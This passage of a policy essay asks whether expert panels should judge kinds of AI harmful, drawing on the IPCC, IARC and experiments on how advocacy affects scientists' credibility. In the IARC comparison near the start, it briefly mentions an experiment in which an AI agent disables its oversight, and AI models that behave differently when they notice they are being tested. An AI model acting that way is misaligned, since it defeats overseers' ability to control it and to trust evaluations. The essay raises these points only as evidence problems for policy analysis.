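Neutrality works for the IPCC partly because it can measure so much. Its scientists estimate that every thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so they can publish the carbon budget for a temperature target and leave readers to subtract emissions from it. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. The UN's AI panel can't state how much more autonomy AI agents can be given before society loses control of them, so when the panel declines to recommend anything, readers have much less to work with. Fossil fuels and AI are more alike commercially, since oil producers and leading AI developers both have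 powerful home governments. Line-by-line approval of the panel's reports would give those governments a chance to delete sentences about AI that they disliked. Approval might also have made it harder for the United States to ignore the panel, although the American departure from the IPCC suggests otherwise.

IARC's method would suit AI paths that already exist, such as agents and open-weight models. A panel could grade the evidence from laboratory tests and from real incidents separately, and publish a rule for combining the grades. An experiment in which an agent disables its oversight would be a little like an animal study that finds tumours. But some AI models, unlike rats, behave differently when they notice they are in an experiment. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a classification could be out of date before the panel published it, whereas glyphosate is the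 same molecule that farmers sprayed in the 1970s. And IARC could draw on studies that followed thousands of farmers for years, while companies hold most of the equivalent records for AI.

If a panel classified a kind of AI as hazardous, the glyphosate case suggests that people outside the panel would soon lose its distinction between hazard and risk. Lawyers would cite the finding in court, companies would publish lists of experts who disagreed, and legislators might threaten the panel's budget. AI companies have at least as much money at stake as Monsanto had. To limit the confusion, the panel could have another body publish an estimate of the risk on the same day, as IARC did with aspartame. For many AI dangers, though, nobody could yet produce a good estimate.

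Of the three cases, mirror bacteria most resemble superintelligence. Nobody has built either one, some leading experts on each are alarmed, and a mistake might be irreversible. But research on mirror life depended on grants, so a few dozen funders could largely stop it by refusing to fund it. Private investors finance the leading AI companies and expect a return. Chemists can also sell mirror drugs without moving towards a mirror cell, whereas each more capable AI model is both a product and a possible step towards superintelligence. A limit set early enough to be safe would therefore take away products that customers already want to buy.

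## Experiments on whether taking a position costs experts trust

Experiments have generally found that scientists lose little credibility by recommending policies, but that a scientific journal loses a lot of trust by endorsing a politician. Researchers have run these experiments for more than a decade, mostly on Americans and mostly with climate scientists as the experts. The experiments test whether people trust experts less once the experts recommend something, as defenders of neutral reports often assume.

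### A climate scientist's Facebook posts

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography of a fictional scientist called Dave Wilson and one of his Facebook posts, then asked how credible he was. One of the team describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. The biography described Wilson as either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist at a local television station, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*.

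ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* describes an experiment in which each participant read one of six posts by Wilson. One post reported a scientific finding, another described the risks of climate change, a third set out the pros and cons of different policies, and a fourth called for action in general. The other two backed specific measures, either limiting carbon emissions from coal plants or building more nuclear plants. Participants found Wilson less credible only when he backed nuclear plants.

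The six posts resemble the scale from description to prohibition. The coal post comes closest to a verdict on a development path, since Wilson wanted limits on a technology that companies were already profiting from. It did no measurable harm to his credibility, but recommending nuclear power did. Limits on coal were also controversial in the United States in 2014, so the usual explanation, that nuclear power is controversial, may not fully explain the difference. Perhaps people expect a climate scientist to oppose coal and are more surprised when he promotes nuclear power.

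*Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to treat them as "a green light" to say anything they liked.

### Advice on flu, coasts and gardens

The same research group then tested more topics. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) asked 2,453 American adults to read part of a newspaper article in which Wilson described the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some versions contained only this information, while others added a mild proposal or a more controversial one.

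Wilson's credibility fell by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale when he called for a law requiring every American to get a flu shot each year. But it rose by 0.26 points when he called for restricting building on the coast, which participants also considered more controversial than the mild alternative. Two mild proposals, tax rebates for solar panels and severe weather alerts, raised it by nearly 0.3 points each. The other four proposals made no reliable difference.

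Beall and colleagues suggest that a flu mandate affects everyone's body, while few people own land by the sea. If they are right, a panel might lose little public trust by saying companies should not build a certain kind of AI, because most people don't build AI. It could lose more by calling for the removal of a chatbot people use every day.

Participants also rated Wilson as more credible if they thought he wanted to serve the public, and less credible if they thought he was promoting himself. Beall and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted speakers more for acting against their own interests. This effect may have helped the biologists who warned against mirror bacteria, since several of them gave up their own research plans.

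A Dutch experiment found a small benefit from advocacy. van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 people a text about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version, an invented professor stuck to the facts, as a "science arbiter" in Pielke's terms. In the other, he was an "issue advocate" who told readers to remove their tiles and wanted the government to encourage this. Readers found the advocate slightly more credible, although average scores in every group were between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7. People who worried little about climate change tended to trust the advocate less. The advocate also mentioned removing the tiles from his own garden, so some readers may have liked the personal tone rather than the advocacy.

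Other studies found that advice does reduce trust. Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020) found that people trusted climate scientists less after a message about the need to change their own behaviour or public policy, according to *Preregistration: Megastudy testing 20 information interventions*, the plan for a larger trial. Even reporting a hazard may carry some risk. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* reports that warnings on controversial issues can affect how credible people find a scientist and what politics they attribute to them.

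*Values in environmental research* describes two experiments in which scientists who publicly acknowledged their values sometimes lost credibility, depending partly on whether people shared those values and whether the scientists were recommending a policy. This complicates the advice, based on Heather Douglas's work, that panels should state the value judgements behind their findings. A panel that explained its standards honestly could be trusted less than one that hid them. This doesn't justify hiding them, but it suggests that panels have an incentive to do so.

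### When a journal endorses a candidate

The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) describes an experiment conducted in the summer of 2021 with 4,260 American adults. About half were told of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design.

Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. Their belief that it was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the range to the bottom fifth if answers followed a bell curve. Their belief that it was unbiased fell by 0.63. When Zhang offered everyone articles about vaccines and new variants of the coronavirus, 37% of the Trump supporters who had read about the new design asked for *Nature*'s, but only 23% of those who had read about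 the endorsement did. Their trust in American scientists in general also fell, but only by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations.

Biden supporters' trust in *Nature*'s knowledge rose by 0.11, and their trust in its impartiality did not reliably change. If the two camps were the same size, average trust in the journal's knowledge would have fallen by about 0.37. The endorsement didn't noticeably change what either camp thought of the candidates.

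Later experiments support the main result. Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science*, tested endorsements from 2020 and 2024 on 6,281 people. According to Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, both moderates and conservatives trusted science less after reading the endorsements, while liberals' trust hardly changed. The researchers called the effects small in *When scientific journals take sides during an election*, an early account of the first two samples in The Conversation. This is compatible with Zhang's results, because the researchers asked mainly about trust in science in general, and Zhang also found only a small loss of that trust.

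Individual scientists also lose credibility when they take sides in party politics. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed profiles of invented academics to 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists. Participants rated politically neutral scientists the most credible, and rated the others lower the more strongly their posts leaned left or right.

Zhang attributes the contrast with Kotcher's results to how far each speaker went. Backing a policy takes more judgement than stating a hazard, and telling people how to vote takes even more. On this account, a body that calls a kind of AI harmful is closer to Wilson speaking about coal than to *Nature* endorsing Biden. But Zhang could not tell whether *Nature* would have lost as much trust by criticising Trump without endorsing his opponent. This matters for AI because people may hear a verdict against a technology as an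 attack on the politician who promotes it. American readers might take a call to stop publishing model weights as criticism of the Trump administration, which encourages the practice.

### Protests

Protesting seems to be riskier than giving advice. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, asked Americans to read about two environmental scientists, one of whom was an activist. In the first study, with 491 participants, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave public lectures and spoke to the media. Participants rated the activist as slightly less competent, by 0.15 standard deviations, but agreed with both scientists about equally.

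In the second study, with 636 participants, the activist was a scientist whom police had arrested for trying to block freight trains. Participants rated the activist's expertise 0.63 standard deviations lower than that of a colleague who only taught and did research. They also trusted other scientists in the activist's field less, by 0.25 standard deviations.

Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found no loss of credibility among 2,856 Americans when a scientist joined a protest against oil and gas drilling. However, they compared that scientist with one who had only endorsed the protest. As Thürmer and colleagues point out, no participant read about a scientist who had stayed out of the dispute. Joining a protest may do little further damage to a scientist's credibility once they have taken a side. Neither joining nor endorsing the protest changed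 what people thought about drilling.

The table puts some of these results on a common scale. The figures for Beall and colleagues are approximate conversions, and the studies used different questions and comparisons, so only large differences mean much.

| Position | Who took it | Change in trust, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rebates for solar panels | Invented scientist | +0.2 |
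| Restrictions on coastal building | Invented scientist | +0.2 |
| Compulsory flu shots | Invented scientist | −0.3 |
| Rallies and letters to politicians | Invented scientist | −0.15 |
| Blocking trains | Invented scientist | −0.6 |
| Endorsing Joe Biden | *Nature* | −0.6 to −0.9 among Trump supporters, +0.1 or less among Biden supporters |

Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on scientists' climate advocacy in *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* and found that its effects depend on the speaker, the audience and the form of advocacy. According to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, they found no consistent evidence that advocacy helps or harms credibility, and the effects they did find were mostly modest. Their review doesn't calculate an average effect, as a meta-analysis would. Several of the reviewers, including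 Dablander, had also run experiments or surveys in this field.

### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that the public doesn't expect scientists to stay out of politics. Cologna, Mede and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) and found that most people in most countries trust scientists. They also write in Social Science Space's *Survey Says … Most People Trust Scientists* (2025) that people want scientists to take an active part in society and policymaking.

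Support for advocacy itself is weaker. Thürmer and colleagues cite figures showing that 54% of people worldwide favour it and 20% oppose it. They report that 51% of people in the United States think scientists should take an active role in policy debates, but the share is 67% among Democrats and 35% among Republicans.

People can want scientists involved in policy and still resent a particular recommendation. Survey respondents who support that involvement may be imagining advice they already agree with, whereas participants in Beall's experiment had to react to a specific proposal, a compulsory flu shot. So the survey is better evidence that people accept scientists' involvement than that they won't hold an unwelcome recommendation against the scientist who makes it.

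Cologna's team also cautions in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) that even a small minority who distrust scientists may affect how policymakers use evidence. This matters especially for AI because a few governments and companies control the leading models, so a panel could be popular in 60 countries and still have no influence over the people who decide what to build.

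### Surprise and silence

Experts seem to lose more trust when they take a position people did not expect. Among Trump supporters in Zhang's experiment, those who had thought *Nature* very unlikely to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had endorsed someone.

An earlier experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, which Beall and colleagues describe, suggests the same thing. The researchers led some people to believe that climate scientists mostly want to inform the public, and led others to believe that the scientists mostly want to persuade it. A persuasive message lowered the first group's trust and raised the second group's.

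Mandates create expectations of this kind. The UN's AI panel says it does not prescribe policy, so it would probably lose more trust by calling for a ban than the EU's expert group did. The Commission had asked that group for recommendations. Governments that want a panel to be able to condemn a kind of AI would do better to say so when they create the panel.

Rabinovich and colleagues also found that purely informative messages lowered trust among people who expected persuasion. There is little other experimental evidence that neutrality can damage credibility. The results on solar rebates, weather alerts and garden tiles offer weaker support: in each case, a scientist who gave only information scored slightly lower than one who added mild advice. Beall and colleagues suggest that people want to know what to do about a risk as well as that it exists.

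None of these experiments tested the kind of silence that matters most in AI policy, in which a body sees a danger, declines to say what should be done, and the harm then occurs. They therefore give no basis for estimating S in the threshold formula, which is the blame for that silence. *Nature*'s editors raised a similar concern when they defended their endorsement after Zhang's study. Stewart-Williams's *Should scientific organizations endorse* quotes them as writing that "when candidates threaten a retreat from reason, science must speak out". That is a moral argument, and a journal could accept it while admitting that it will lose readers' trust.

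The experiments also don't test false balance, which means presenting a poorly supported view as the equal of a well supported one. Readers of the *International AI Safety Report* might feel misled if they later learned that one of the groups it calls "some experts" was tiny. Researchers could test this by showing people the same passage with and without the size of each group, then revealing the true figures and asking how much they trust the report.

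### Experiments on AI

Critics often say that warnings about superintelligence distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim on 10,800 people. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about present harms or about benefits. The catastrophe headlines did not reduce concern about present problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants worried more about these problems than about extinction.

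Hoes and Gilardi's result weakens the objection that naming superintelligence as harmful distracts people from present harms. But their study measured people's worries, not their trust in whoever gave the warning. Legislators could also neglect present harms for lack of time, even if voters stay worried about both.

For *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) surveyed a panel of American adults about AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought AI scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. Political ideology predicted opinions of AI scientists much less well than opinions of climate scientists.

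Both findings suggest that AI experts might be able to call for limits without losing much public trust. A scientist who argues for restraint is responding to a complaint people already have about the field, and the public has not yet divided along party lines as it has over climate change. This is an inference, because Walter and colleagues did not test how people react to such a call. It could also stop being true if the American parties took opposite sides on whether to build a particular kind of AI.

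### Official bodies and governments

The speakers in all these experiments were scientists or journals. None was an official body that named a kind of AI as harmful, so applying the results to the UN panel or the EU's expert group takes some guesswork. An official body might keep more trust than Wilson because dozens of experts stand behind its statement, or lose more because people may think it should serve everyone, including those who disagree. Pielke thinks speaking politically does much more harm to institutions than to individual scientists.

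Participants also read Wilson's advice with no rebuttal from the coal industry or anyone else, whereas Monsanto and its allies attacked IARC's finding on glyphosate for years. If a panel condemned a profitable kind of AI, the companies that make it would dispute the judgment, and most people would hear both sides.

The experiments are even less informative about governments. A minister who dislikes a verdict can withdraw funding or ignore the next report, even while fully trusting the science. Pielke recounts a 2006 interview in which he asked Frank Press, who had led the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s, why it never studied President Reagan's proposed missile defence system, known as "Star Wars". Press said that about 60% of the Academy's members had signed a petition against the system. He believed politicians would therefore have dismissed any report on it, even one by a balanced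 committee.

By this account, the members' advocacy silenced the Academy, although the Academy itself had taken no position. The same could happen to a panel whose chair campaigns in public, as Yoshua Bengio does. But the story is one man's recollection after two decades, and his claim was never tested because the Academy never published a report. One campaigning co-chair among 40 members is also a much weaker signal than a petition signed by most of an academy.

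Finally, most of these researchers measured trust within minutes of a single message. Zhang could not say whether the damage to *Nature* lasted. Pielke notes that the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in scientists fell from 39% in 2020 to 23% in 2023. The journals' endorsements came early in that period, but so did the quarrels over masks and vaccines, and nobody can tell from the polls how much each contributed. A panel that reports every year might lose a little trust each time it gave a verdict. Or people might come to expect verdicts, and if much of the damage comes from surprise, the first verdict would reduce trust the most.
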